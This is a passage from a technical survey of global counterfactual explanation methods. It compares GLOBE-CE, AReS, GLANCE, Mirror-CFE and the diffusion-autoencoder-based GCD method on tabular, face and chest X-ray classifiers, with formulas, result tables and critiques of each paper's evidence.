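The definition counts an input as flipped if any step up to *K* flips it, because an input can flip and then flip back. For example, the point at (−2, 0) enters the disc at step 1 and leaves it at step 3, so checking only step 4 would count it as unflipped.

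### GLOBE-CE: shifting the rows of a table

Global directions are simplest to use on tabular data, where a direction is a set of changes to named features and no generator is needed. Ley and colleagues designed GLOBE-CE mainly to study recourse, the changes that would get a rejected person a better decision, such as loan approval.

Earlier global methods looked for one fixed change, or a few, to apply to every input. Suppose three rejected applicants need to move 1, 2 and 6 units along the same direction. A fixed change that works for all three has to move each of them 6 units, while a fixed change of 2 units leaves one applicant rejected. If each applicant moves only as far as necessary, all three succeed and the average move is 3 units.

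GLOBE-CE has four steps:

1. Collect the inputs that the model rejects.
2. Draw many random shifts, all with the same cost. In the experiments, moving a continuous feature by a tenth of its range costs 1, changing a category costs 1, and every shift costs 2.
3. Apply each shift to all the rejected inputs, and keep the one that changes the most decisions.
4. Multiply that shift by a series of numbers *k* from 0 to 5, and record the smallest *k* that changes the decision on each input.

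The limit of 5 caps the cost at 10, equivalent to moving one feature across its whole range. Ley and colleagues take this as the most a person could feasibly do. The third step compares the shifts at a low, fixed cost of 2, which also avoids the problem with unlimited steps, because a shift almost parallel to the boundary changes few decisions at that cost.

Any method that produces local counterfactuals can supply the shifts, not only random sampling. For neural networks, Ley and colleagues describe using gradients to lower the average rejection score over all rejected inputs. When one direction isn't enough, a variant called dGLOBE-CE uses three, adding each new direction for the decisions that the earlier ones don't change.

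### Reading a scaled shift as rules

A number can't be added directly to a job category the way it can to an income. Models usually store a category as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the current value. GLOBE-CE adds the shift to this row and takes the position with the largest number as the new value.

Ley and colleagues prove that the outcome is always a simple rule. Whatever value the input started with, it either keeps that value or switches to the one that the shift raises most. If the shift adds δ*ᵢ* to value *i* and its largest entry is δ_max, inputs with value *i* switch once

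$$k > \frac{1}{\delta_{\max} - \delta_i}$$

For a feature with four values and the shift (0, −1, 1, 0.5), every change is to value 3, because the third entry is the largest. Inputs with value 2 switch when the step *k* passes 0.5, those with value 1 when it passes 1, and those with value 4 when it passes 2. As *k* grows, the rule changes from "if 2, then 3" to "if 1 or 2, then 3" and finally to "if 1, 2 or 4, then 3".

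Listing the rules in the order they take effect presents the flip-rate curve in a readable form. In one example from German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, the first three rules all move applicants to the same account status and together change 81.2 percent of the rejections, at an average cost of 1. A rule about having a telephone raises this to 83.7 percent, and one about employment raises it to 93.9 percent, at an average cost of 1.12. Most of this shift's effect therefore comes from the change in account status. Each feature can have only one destination, so the chart can't contain a rule such as "if A, then B or C".

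### Coverage, cost and time against AReS

Ley and colleagues compared GLOBE-CE with AReS, a rule-based method that Rawal and Lakkaraju published in 2020. AReS produces rules with two conditions and a change, such as "if sex is male, and if salary is below $50,000, then salary above $50,000". It first has to divide continuous features into ranges. It then finds combinations of values that are common in the data, assembles them into thousands of candidate rules, and searches for a small set that works well together. Because AReS is slow, Ley and colleagues also wrote a faster version, Fast AReS, which evaluates fewer candidates and chooses the changes more selectively.

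They used four public datasets: COMPAS, on reoffending by criminal defendants, German Credit, Default Credit, on missed card payments, and HELOC, on home-equity loans. For the neural networks, the coverage, average cost and computing time were:

| Dataset | AReS | Fast AReS | GLOBE-CE, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 51%, 2.31, 101 s | 64%, 1.45, 32 s | 66%, 1.53, 7 s |
| German Credit | 73%, 1.6, 2,712 s | 72%, 1.43, 13 s | 85%, 1.2, 2 s |
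| Default Credit | 7%, 1.0, 7,984 s | 99.8%, 4.2, 37 s | 98.5%, 1.3, 4 s |
| HELOC | 5%, 1.0, 9,999 s | 52%, 5.5, 109 s | 93%, 4.3, 5 s |

They repeated the comparison with boosted decision trees and logistic regression, which makes twelve combinations of model and dataset. A single direction had higher coverage than AReS in eleven and than Fast AReS in nine, and it never took more than ten seconds.

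The average cost includes only the inputs whose decisions changed. AReS has the lowest average cost on Default Credit and HELOC, but it changed so few decisions there that it may have reached only the easiest cases. Low coverage can also result from the model rather than the method. Ley and colleagues attribute the 66 percent coverage on COMPAS to the model, because no change within the cost limit succeeded for the remaining defendants.

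On Default Credit, coverage rises from 7 percent with AReS to 99.8 percent with Fast AReS, which shows that the original method's low coverage there came largely from its search and not from its use of rules. GLOBE-CE's advantage over Fast AReS on that dataset is its lower cost, 1.3 against 4.2, which a variable step should help reduce. Ley and colleagues ran their own implementation of AReS, which differs slightly from the original, and they acknowledge that it may not be the most efficient possible. The running times are therefore weaker evidence than the coverage and cost.

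### Whether people can find a bias with it

Ley and colleagues then tested whether people could use the explanations to find a recourse bias, which exists when rejected members of one group need to make harder changes than those of another. They recruited 24 people with a background in machine learning and gave half of them explanations from AReS and the other half explanations from GLOBE-CE. They excluded seven people who answered a comprehension question wrongly and equalised the group sizes, which left eight participants per method for the analysis.

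The first model was a small decision tree with a recourse bias against men, even though its rules were stricter for women. Of the rejected women, 90 percent needed only to gain healthcare, a change with a cost of 1, while 90 percent of the rejected men needed a change with a cost of 2. The second model was a linear classifier with a recourse bias against a group defined by foreign-worker status. The lowest possible costs for this model are known exactly, and the costs GLOBE-CE found were close to them.

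| Model | Method | Said there was a bias | Described it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | AReS | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Decision tree | GLOBE-CE | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Linear classifier | AReS | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Linear classifier | GLOBE-CE | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The study is very small. If the method made no difference, all seven correct answers for the decision tree would fall in the GLOBE-CE group about once in 1,400 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For the linear classifier, all four correct answers would fall in that group about once in 26 times, which is much weaker evidence.

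It's also unclear how much of the difference came from using a direction. For the decision tree, Ley and colleagues say that participants needed to know what share of people each rule applied to in order to answer correctly, and GLOBE-CE's chart showed these shares. A version of AReS that showed them too might have done as well. The result for the linear classifier depends more directly on the search, because a method that finds larger changes than necessary for one group can make the classifier look biased or hide a real bias. To reduce this risk, Ley and colleagues recommend trying the same random shifts on both groups and applying each group's best direction to the other.

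### One direction or a few fixed changes

*GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) objects that a variable step makes an explanation look simpler than it is. If every rejected applicant has a different step, the single direction amounts to as many different changes as there are applicants. In the paper's example, the easiest changes for two applicants point in different directions. The best shared direction still requires a different step for each applicant, and giving each applicant their own easiest change would help both with less total effort.

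Their own method, GLANCE, returns a small number of fixed changes. They limited each method to four changes and repeated the test on five splits of the data. GLOBE-CE was erratic under this limit. With a neural network on HELOC, its coverage averaged 43 percent with a standard deviation of 47 points, so it must have worked well on some splits and hardly at all on others. The main version of GLANCE averaged 99.9 percent and barely varied. With logistic regression, whose boundary is flat, GLOBE-CE covered 99.9 percent of HELOC on every split, with smaller changes than GLANCE. GLOBE-CE was also the fastest method, taking under 20 seconds in every case.

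The objection is strong when the aim is advice, since a bank can't easily publish thousands of different recommendations. It matters less for explaining a classifier, because the spread of the steps shows how far the inputs lie from the boundary in that direction.

In a more independent comparison, *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ran 14 counterfactual methods with the same data splits and models. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE, the latter limited to a single group, changed all or nearly all of the decisions. AReS often failed, and succeeded on only 17 percent of the inputs in Adult, a census dataset on income. Furman and colleagues attribute the gap to step size, which they say both successful methods vary and AReS keeps fixed. But Kavouras and colleagues describe GLANCE as using fixed changes. A fixed change can alter every decision if it is large enough, and GLANCE did move inputs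 further than GLOBE-CE in this benchmark. The results are therefore stronger evidence that varying the step reduces how far inputs must move than that it is necessary for high coverage.

For all three methods, the changed inputs also varied widely in how realistic they were. Furman and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of applying one transformation to very different inputs and still producing plausible data.

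### Global and local necessary reasons

The term "global counterfactual" can also mean something other than a direction. For models that classify graphs, such as molecules, *GCFX* (Hu and Liu, 2026) uses it for a small set of example graphs that together provide a nearby counterfactual for as many inputs as possible. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) formally defines the possible meanings for classifiers whose features each take finitely many values.

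Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. If it's hot, the answer is the beach. If it's mild and she likes climbing, or freezing and she likes skiing, the answer is the mountains. Otherwise, the answer is the cinema.

A global necessary reason for a class is a set of feature values that every input in the class has. "Hot" is a necessary reason for the beach, because the classifier never predicts the beach without it. The mountains have no necessary reason, because the two combinations of values that lead to that prediction have no value in common.

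A local necessary reason is a set of values in one input such that replacing all of them, with any alternatives, changes the decision when the rest of the input stays the same. On a mild day with a climber, "mild" is a local necessary reason for choosing the mountains, because a hot day would mean the beach and a freezing one the cinema. It isn't a global necessary reason, because the classifier also chooses the mountains on freezing days with a skier. Some inputs have no local necessary reason, such as a freezing day with a reader, when the classifier chooses the cinema.

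Amgoud and Cooper prove that this gap is unavoidable. No method that uses only values shared by the whole class can give a non-empty explanation for every input and every classifier. A global sufficient reason, by contrast, always exists. It is a set of values whose presence rules out a class, as "mild" rules out the beach. But a class can have many of them. The beach has eight, compared with one global necessary reason.

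They also show that nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce something weaker, which they call a credulous sufficient reason, a change that alters the decision on one input but isn't guaranteed to do so on others. If the reader switches to skiing on a freezing day, the answer changes to the mountains, but on a mild day a skier still goes to the cinema.

A latent direction has no finite list of named values, so it doesn't fit these definitions exactly. The closest match is a large collection of credulous sufficient reasons that all use the same change. A flip rate of 96 percent means the change is enough to flip 96 percent of the inputs tested, each at some permitted step. This doesn't make the change necessary, because a quite different direction might flip the same inputs.

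## Choosing the generative model in which to search

GLOBE-CE shifts the values in the named columns of a table. A photograph has no such columns, so the analyst has to use the coordinates of a generative model instead. The choice of model limits which changes an explanation can contain.

### Why pixels will not do

A direction in pixel space is one fixed pattern of brightness and colour, added to every photograph at different strengths. Mouths and foreheads occupy different pixels in different photographs, so no fixed pattern can close every mouth or wrinkle every forehead. A separate pixel search for each photograph usually ends in an adversarial example, because real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, *LeapFactual*, 2025).

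The usual remedy is to put a generator *G* in front of the classifier and search over latent vectors *z̃*. The counterfactual objective becomes

$$L(\tilde{z}) = f(G(\tilde{z})) + \lambda \cdot s(x, G(\tilde{z}))$$

Every candidate is now an image that the generator can produce. This rules out most meaningless noise, but also any real feature that the generator cannot produce. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies on a metal marker that one hospital places in the corner of its films, but the generator was trained on films with the corners cropped off. No latent vector produces a marker, so no direction can add or remove one, and the explanation will show only the other features that change the score.

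The generator's training images should resemble the classifier's inputs. For the CelebA-HQ faces, Sobieski and Biecek could use an existing diffusion autoencoder trained on a different collection of portraits, but for chest X-rays they had to train a new one.

### How a diffusion autoencoder encodes and redraws a face

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Each training example mixes an image *x*₀ with random noise ε:

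$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number α*ₜ* falls towards zero as the noise level *t* rises. An ordinary diffusion network predicts the noise ε from *xₜ* and *t*. Preechakul and colleagues add a third input, the semantic code, which is typically 512 numbers that an encoder computes from the clean image. The encoder and the denoising network train together. When the noise is heavy, the network can predict ε much better if the code contains information about the image that the noise hides. Because the code is so small, the encoder learns to store mainly the image's overall appearance.

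To draw an image, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Diffusion autoencoders do this with a procedure called DDIM. At each step, the network's noise estimate ε̂ gives an estimate of the clean image, and DDIM mixes the two again at a slightly lower noise level:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat{\varepsilon}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{\varepsilon}$$

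Neither formula contains a random number, so the same two codes always give the same image. Replacing *t* − 1 with *t* + 1 in the second formula reverses the process, turning a photograph step by step into a noise map the size of the image. This map is the second code, which holds the fine detail.

Preechakul and colleagues tested reconstruction on 30,000 CelebA-HQ faces outside the training data. With both the semantic code and the noise map, the average LPIPS distance between the original and regenerated face was 0.011. It rose to 0.073 when they replaced the noise map with random noise, and to 0.078 when they kept both codes but used ten steps instead of a hundred.

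Editing a face along a direction *d* takes four steps:

1. Compute the semantic code with the encoder.
2. Run DDIM in reverse to get the noise map.
3. Add α*d* to the semantic code and leave the noise map unchanged.
4. Run DDIM forwards from the noise map, using the new semantic code.

There are good reasons to edit only the semantic code. When Preechakul and colleagues kept it fixed and drew new noise maps, only minor details of the hair, skin, eyes and mouth changed, whereas a new semantic code gave a different person. When they moved in small steps between the noise maps of two faces in an ordinary diffusion model, the images in between resembled neither person, so a direction in that space has no consistent meaning. Keeping the noise map fixed also helps preserve the details of the original photograph.

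### The reconstruction gap

Before searching for a direction, the analyst should check whether regeneration alone changes the classifier's output. The reconstruction gap is the difference between the classifier's score on an image and its score on the same image after encoding and regeneration. Measuring it takes four steps:

1. Encode every image in the evaluation set and regenerate it without any edit, at the same resolution and with the same number of diffusion steps as the later edits will use.
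2. Score each original and its regenerated copy with the classifier.
3. Subtract one score from the other, and record the mean and spread of the differences for each starting class.
4. Count the images whose decision has changed.

The mean captures a consistent shift. For example, a generator that smooths skin might make most faces score younger. The spread captures shifts that cancel out in the mean, and the count is the number of decisions the generator changes by itself.

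The flip rate should start from the classifier's decision on the regenerated image, because regeneration alone can change that decision. Suppose regeneration changes it from "young" to "old" for 60 of 1,000 faces, and the total rises to 100 after edits with a small maximum step. Compared with the original photographs, the flip rate is 10 percent, but the direction flipped only 40 of the 940 faces that were still "young" after regeneration, or 4.3 percent. The report should also give the number of faces whose classification changed before any edit.

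It is useful to compare the gap with the change in score that the direction produces, since there is no fixed limit for an acceptable gap. If edits typically move the score by 3 and regeneration moves it by 0.1, the generator has little influence on the result. If regeneration moves it by 1, a good part of the explanation may reflect the generator rather than the classifier.

A small gap is necessary but doesn't show that the generator can edit the features that matter, because the noise map can carry a feature through regeneration even if no change to the semantic code can alter it. Preechakul and colleagues warn that the noise map can allow images unlike the training data to be reconstructed well even though their semantic codes may no longer be interpretable. Regenerating each image again with its own semantic code and a random noise map helps detect the problem. If the scores change much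 more than in the first regeneration, the classifier probably depends on detail that edits to the semantic code won't show.

One of Sobieski and Biecek's experiments shows why these checks matter. They used an autoencoder trained on celebrity faces to explain a classifier of everyday objects. Single directions changed the classifier's decision from "military uniform" to "pajama" for 91 percent of images, from "banjo" to "acoustic guitar" for 88 percent and from "cowboy hat" to "sombrero" for 90 percent. They conclude that the method still works when the autoencoder's training data don't represent the test images. The decisions did change, but a model trained on faces has had little chance to learn what a banjo looks like, so the edits may not show anything a person would recognise as a guitar. Sobieski and Biecek also shrank the images to 128 pixels square for the autoencoder and enlarged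 them afterwards, which alone could change some decisions.

### StyleGAN, ALAE and the diffusion autoencoder compared

Sobieski and Biecek also ran their search, which needs only the classifier's scores, in the latent spaces of two other generators. StyleGAN-XL is a large generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of generator that learns by trying to fool a second network trained to detect generated images. ALAE is an autoencoder that also uses this kind of training. The results for CelebA-HQ were:

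| Generator | Decision | Flip rate | FID | Same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion autoencoder | Age | 96.0% | 9.47 | 99.0% |
| StyleGAN-XL | Age | 76% | 27.2 | 82.3% |
| ALAE | Age | 71% | 21.3 | 79.2% |
| Diffusion autoencoder | Smile | 97.5% | 7.26 | 99.0% |
| StyleGAN-XL | Smile | 92% | 16.4 | 79.2% |
| ALAE | Smile | 98% | 14.9 | 72.1% |

FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of edited faces that a face-recognition network still accepted as the original person.

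All three latent spaces contain directions that flip most decisions, so global directions aren't unique to diffusion autoencoders. For smiles, ALAE's flip rate was even slightly higher than the diffusion autoencoder's. But more than a quarter of ALAE's edited faces no longer passed as the same person, and when an edit changes so many things, a viewer can't tell which of them affected the decision.

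Sobieski and Biecek attribute the difference mainly to the other two models' weaker generation and reconstruction. This is plausible, but they ran those models with the settings from their work with the diffusion autoencoder, so better settings might narrow the difference. The table also doesn't separate the damage caused by regeneration from the damage caused by the edit. Measuring the reconstruction gap for each model would do this.

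StyleGAN is known to reconstruct photographs poorly. It has no encoder, so the analyst usually has to search for a latent vector that reproduces the photograph, a process called inversion. In Preechakul and colleagues' test, inverting an earlier version, StyleGAN2, into 512 numbers gave an LPIPS distance of 0.168, more than twice that of the diffusion autoencoder's 512-number semantic code with random noise. Using 7,168 numbers reduced StyleGAN2's distance only to 0.114.

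StyleGAN is faster than a diffusion autoencoder because it generates an image in a single pass. Sobieski and Biecek use 250 passes to decode each image and try 128 steps along the direction, so one face takes 32,000 passes, compared with 128 for a GAN. StyleGAN also has style coordinates, which control the image at separate scales, from coarse shape to fine texture. Each attribute that StylEx finds, such as glasses, is one of these coordinates. For an existing classifier and real photographs, the diffusion autoencoder is still usually the better choice if the extra computing time is acceptable.

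### Large text-to-image models

For some classifiers, there is too little data available to train a generator. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, can already draw most everyday things. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Schrodi, Farid and colleagues) used one such model, without training it on each dataset, to explain classifiers of objects, faces, pets and flowers.

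Schrodi and colleagues' method adds noise to the photograph and then removes it step by step, while the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the target class. It therefore needs white-box access, and because it guides each photograph separately, it produces local counterfactuals and no shared direction. In one case, the classifier had wrongly labelled a bird as a kite, and the counterfactual gave the bird the white head of an adult bald eagle. This suggested that the classifier failed on young bald eagles, which don't have white heads yet. The researchers then collected photographs of such eagles from the internet, and the classifier got 88 percent of them wrong.

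Using the classifier's gradient directly gave blurry, unrealistic images. Schrodi and colleagues therefore compare it, patch by patch, with the change the text-to-image model would make for the target label, and set the gradient to zero where the two point in very different directions. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals, this filter improved FID from 38.0 to 21.0 but reduced the flip rate from 98.5 to 84.4 percent.

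The filter can hide a classifier's flaws from an auditor. For example, if a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them, but the text-to-image model doesn't associate wolves with snow, the filter may remove the change that would have exposed the classifier's reliance on snow. Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress the classifier's signal, but argue that, unlike a second classifier, it adds no features of its own.

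They support this by testing an earlier method, DVCE, which keeps the changes visible by using a second classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. When they removed the classifier under investigation and kept only the second one, the counterfactuals in their examples looked very similar to those made with both. DVCE's images therefore reveal little about the classifier they are supposed to explain. Anyone who adds an auxiliary model to a search can run the same test.

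Schrodi and colleagues expect current text-to-image models to do worse on specialised material such as biomedical images, so a hospital would probably do better to train a smaller generator on its own scans. Text-to-image models can also have social biases.

### Flow models

A normalizing flow is a network that converts complicated data into a simple distribution through reversible steps, so it can calculate how probable any given point is. GANs and diffusion models don't offer this directly. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) searches for counterfactuals in an autoencoder's latent space. Its objective penalises latent vectors to which the flow assigns low probability for the target class.

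A probable latent vector doesn't guarantee a realistic picture. On the CelebA faces, an older method, REVISE, found vectors with a higher log density than Lenkiewicz and colleagues' method did (−1,909 against −1,951), but its images were far less realistic, with an FID of 443 against 124. On handwritten digits, their method achieved the highest density. Lenkiewicz and colleagues leave a comparison with diffusion methods to future work, so there is little reason yet to prefer a flow for photographs.

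Cao and colleagues instead train a flow to move between random vectors and the latent vectors of images that the classifier puts in a given class. They run it backwards with the current class to remove information about that class, then forwards with the target class to add information about the target. Training needs only the classifier's predicted labels, so the method also works when gradients are unavailable, or even when the "classifier" is a group of human annotators.

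The counterfactuals can move well past the classifier's boundary, to images typical of the target class. Cao and colleagues see this as an advantage, because images just past the boundary often lack the features of a real member of the class. But it makes the images harder to use as explanations, because the flow learns how images labelled "old" differ from the rest, including differences that have no effect on the classifier. If old people in the dataset more often appear against dark backgrounds, the flow may darken the background even though the classifier ignores it.

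### Mirror-CFE and the classifier's own features

In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) object to using any outside encoder and generator. Such models organise images by their own features, so Chowdhury and colleagues argue that the resulting counterfactuals don't show the features and boundaries the classifier learned. Their method, Mirror-CFE, uses the classifier as the encoder and searches among the vectors it computes just before its final layer.

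The final layer is linear, so the boundary between two classes is flat in this space. Let *z* be the feature vector of the original image, and let *w*·*z* + *b* be the target class's score minus the original class's score. Mirror-CFE treats the boundary as a mirror and moves *z* towards its reflection:

$$z_k = z - 2k\,\frac{w \cdot z + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

At *k* = 0.5 the point is on the boundary, and at *k* = 1 it is the mirror image. If the original class starts with a lead of 2, its lead falls to 1 at *k* = 0.25 and 0 at *k* = 0.5, and the target class leads by 2 at *k* = 1. The vector *w* is the same for every image, so for two classes Mirror-CFE in effect uses one global direction and calculates each step exactly. With more classes, it adjusts the end point numerically because the other classes also affect the probabilities.

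Chowdhury and colleagues still have to train a generator to turn feature vectors into images. They train it on real images, against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Features the generator can't draw will therefore be missing from these explanations too.

The classifier's features also leave out much of the fine detail needed to draw a realistic image. For larger images, the generator produced blurry or artificial pictures until Chowdhury and colleagues gave it information from the classifier's earlier layers and added modules to edit that information. Without the editing, the generator nearly copied the original face, and only 3 percent of decisions about whether the mouth was open changed. With all the modules, 94 percent changed. The visible result therefore depends heavily on trained parts outside the classifier.

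Searching in the classifier's own space doesn't prevent adversarial examples either. In Chowdhury and colleagues' illustrations, the first image past the boundary was adversarial for two of the three pairs of clothing types and for the blood cells, and recognisable changes appeared only nearer the reflection. On their three smaller datasets, the classifier's confidence in the generated images was on average within 3 percentage points of the intended value. But the generator was trained to match that value, so the agreement doesn't prove that the visible change moved the score.

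Searching with an outside generator doesn't completely bypass the classifier's boundary, because the classifier scores each finished image. The objection still holds in part, since the generator limits which ways across the boundary the search can find and may change other things in the image too. Mirror-CFE reduces this problem, but it needs white-box access and a classifier that averages its last feature maps over the whole image, which few vision transformers do. Someone who can only query the classifier has to rely on an outside generator.

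## Finding a direction by querying the classifier

Global Counterfactual Directions (GCD), the method of Sobieski and Biecek, finds a global direction using only scores from the classifier. It also needs a trained diffusion autoencoder, one starting photograph and a few thousand queries. GCD trains a small network, the proxy, to approximate the counterfactual loss near the photograph, and uses the proxy's gradient with respect to the photograph's semantic code as the direction. A black-box analyst can't compute the gradient of the loss itself, and even with white-box access, the calculation would have to run back through the classifier and up to 250 denoising passes.

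### From one photograph to a g-direction

The search has six steps:

1. Encode the photograph *x*, called the source image, into its semantic code *z* (512 numbers) and its noise map. The noise map stays fixed from here on.
2. Draw random vectors δ uniformly from a ball of radius 4 in the latent space, and add each one to *z*.
3. Generate an image *x̃* from each perturbed code.
4. Record the classifier's score *f*(*x̃*) and the LPIPS distance *s*(*x*, *x̃*) for each image.
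5. Train the proxy to predict both numbers from the perturbed code. It has five linear layers, with 512, 256, 128, 64 and 2 outputs, and its training loss is the sum of the two mean squared errors.
6. Compute the gradient of the proxy's approximate counterfactual loss at *z*, and scale it to length 1.

If *p_f* and *p_s* are the proxy's predictions of the score and the distance, the gradient is

$$d_g = \nabla_z\bigl(p_f(z) + \lambda\,p_s(z)\bigr)$$

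Sobieski and Biecek call this vector the g-direction. A gradient points uphill, so an edit that should lower the loss moves along −*d_g*.

To explain a new image, the analyst encodes it, tries 128 evenly spaced steps between 0 and 3 along the chosen direction *d*, and keeps the step with the lowest counterfactual loss:

$$\alpha = \arg\min_{\alpha_k}\,\bigl[f(\tilde{x}_k) + \lambda\,s(x, \tilde{x}_k)\bigr], \qquad \tilde{x}_k = G(z + \alpha_k d)$$

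Here *x* and *z* belong to the new image, and the generator *G* also uses that image's own noise map. The real classifier scores all 128 images, so errors in the proxy can make a direction less effective but can't produce a false flip.

The line search keeps the step with the lowest loss, so it can return an unflipped image even when another step would flip it, as in the earlier example with λ at 20. Counting flips only among the returned images can therefore give a slightly lower flip rate than counting a flip at any permitted step.

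### Radius, sample size and λ

Sobieski and Biecek tried radii from 1 to 8. With many samples, a radius of 4 gave the lowest counterfactual loss. Radii of 6 and 8 did better only with few samples, and a radius of 1 gave the highest loss overall.

The geometry of the latent space suggests why. In 512 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface, so with a radius of 4, more than 99 percent of the perturbations are between 3.95 and 4 long. By the 1/√512 rule given earlier, each one typically moves only about 0.18 along any particular direction. With a radius of 1, this falls to 0.04, which probably changes the score too little for the proxy to learn much. If the ball is very large, one gradient can't describe the loss well across it.

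The loss levelled off after about eight batches of 1,024 generated images, and was already close to its final value after one. This is plausible because the gradient has 512 unknown slopes, so one batch gives two samples per slope and eight batches give 16.

The results were more sensitive to the choice of λ. Values from 0.0625 to 1 produced valid counterfactuals, while at 2 and 4 the edited image never crossed the threshold. Sobieski and Biecek chose 1. The right value depends on the scale of the classifier's scores, so someone with a different classifier can't simply copy it. Multiplying every score by ten leaves all the decisions unchanged but has the same effect on the search as dividing λ by ten.

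In principle, λ should matter more in the line search than in the g-direction. The distance from the source image is close to its minimum at the source's own code, so its true gradient there is nearly zero. But the proxy has very few samples that close to the source, so its estimate of that gradient may be inaccurate.

### What the search costs

At Sobieski and Biecek's 250 denoising passes per image, the totals are:

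| Task | Images generated and scored | Denoising passes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a direction with one batch | 1,024 | 256,000 |
| Finding a direction with eight batches | 8,192 | 2,048,000 |
| Explaining one new image | 128 | 32,000 |
| Explaining 1,000 new images | 128,000 | 32,000,000 |

Each encoded image needs another 100 passes for its noise map. Finding the direction takes as much computation as explaining 64 images, so in a study of 1,000 images the line searches account for about 94 percent of the total. The description of GCD as needing "only a single image" is accurate for finding the direction, but it doesn't cover the computation needed to use or test it.

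A graphics processor can generate all 128 steps for an image in parallel, which takes less time than generating them one after another. The number of queries may matter more if the classifier's owner charges for each one. Sobieski and Biecek's plots show the classifier's confidence falling smoothly along the g-direction. Where it does, a binary search would find the step at which the prediction flips in about seven queries. But the plots include only images whose prediction the direction flipped, and a binary search can miss a flip if the prediction later flips back.

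### Moving both classes

The formulas assume that the image starts with a positive score. In the age example, moving along −*d_g* lowers the score, which turns young faces old. A face that is already old should just look older to the classifier.

The published pseudocode has no separate rule for the old faces. It minimises *f* for every image and tries only steps from 0 to 3. Yet one plot combines images from both classes and shows the classifier's confidence in its original decision falling for each task. Sobieski and Biecek presumably either reversed the direction and the sign of the score for one class or used a second direction, but they don't say which.

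Reversing the direction is the simplest option, though it isn't quite what the loss calls for. For an old face, the loss to minimise is −*f* + λ*s*, where the score changes sign and the distance doesn't. Because the proxy predicts the two separately, the analyst can compute a direction for old faces from the same trained proxy:

$$d_{\text{old}} = -\nabla_z\bigl(-p_f(z) + \lambda\,p_s(z)\bigr)$$

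This requires no extra queries if the old faces are close enough to the source for its proxy to be informative. Training a second proxy around an old face would be safer. Either way, the analyst should report a separate flip rate for each starting class. Sobieski and Biecek publish only a combined rate.

### Flip rates on faces and chest X-rays

Sobieski and Biecek tested GCD on classifiers of age and smiling, using one source image and one g-direction for each task. On CelebA-HQ, the flip rates were 96.0 percent for age and 97.5 percent for smiling, the same figures as in the comparison of generators. On CelebA, a larger collection of lower-resolution photographs, the rates were 96.0 and 97.2 percent.

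The method was also tested on CheXpert, a collection of about 200,000 chest X-rays, with a classifier that detects several findings. The g-directions flipped 91.4 percent of decisions about lung opacity, 91.1 percent for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 89.4 percent for support devices such as tubes. The rates were lower for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), at 78.3 percent, and for lung lesions, at 74.7 percent. One direction can thus flip most decisions on images other than centred portraits, but about a quarter of the lesion decisions didn't change within the permitted steps.

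### GCD against TiME, DiME and ACE

Sobieski and Biecek compare GCD most closely with three diffusion-based methods by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie. DiME and ACE are white-box methods that use the classifier's gradients to edit each image separately. TiME is a black-box method built on Stable Diffusion. It learns one artificial word for the general look of the classifier's training images and another for each predicted class, then uses these words to guide the edit. This requires many training images with the classifier's predictions. TiME's generator also has about six times as many parameters as GCD's.

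For age on CelebA-HQ, the results were:

| Method | Access | Flip rate | FID | Same person | Attributes changed | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCD | Black-box | 96.0% | 9.47 | 99.0% | 4.51 | 0.30 |
| TiME | Black-box | 89.9% | 20.9 | 79.3% | 4.19 | 0.31 |
| DiME | White-box | 97.0% | 18.7 | 95.0% | 2.10 | 0.56 |
| ACE (ℓ₁ version) | White-box | 95.0% | 5.31 | 99.6% | 1.53 | 0.40 |

The number of attributes changed comes from a separate network that recognises facial attributes, and a lower number is better. COUT measures how the probabilities of the old and new class change as the original image turns into the counterfactual. A higher score is better and means that the new class gains probability earlier in the transition.

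GCD beat TiME on six of eight measures for age and six of eight for smiling. It did worse on COUT for both. It also changed more attributes than TiME for age, and did worse for smiling on correlation difference, a measure designed for attributes that tend to occur together.

The white-box methods have a clearer advantage on the measures that matter most for understanding an explanation. GCD's age edits changed about 4.5 attributes on average, three times as many as ACE's, so a viewer has more possible causes to choose between. GCD also had lower COUT than DiME and both versions of ACE in all four face tasks, which suggests that more of each edit has little to do with the decision. Sobieski and Biecek note that black-box methods are prone to irrelevant changes because scores alone give a weaker signal than gradients.

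sFID, a version of FID that compares the edited images with originals other than their own, is among the measures on which GCD did best against the white-box methods. For age on CelebA-HQ, GCD scored 10.1 and ACE 21.7, even though ACE had the lower ordinary FID. Sobieski and Biecek took the other methods' CelebA-HQ figures from earlier papers and calculated their own by splitting the images into four subsets, so part of the gap may come from how the scores were calculated. On CelebA they had to train TiME themselves and used its default settings, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

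Bender and colleagues, who developed their own gradient-based method, describe GCD and TiME as "weaker on the metrics". This is fair for COUT, but GCD's flip rates and realism are often close to those of the white-box methods.

### More directions from the proxy's curvature

A single g-direction gives each image one counterfactual. To find more, Sobieski and Biecek compute the proxy's Hessian, a 512-by-512 table of second derivatives that describes how the approximate loss curves around the source image:

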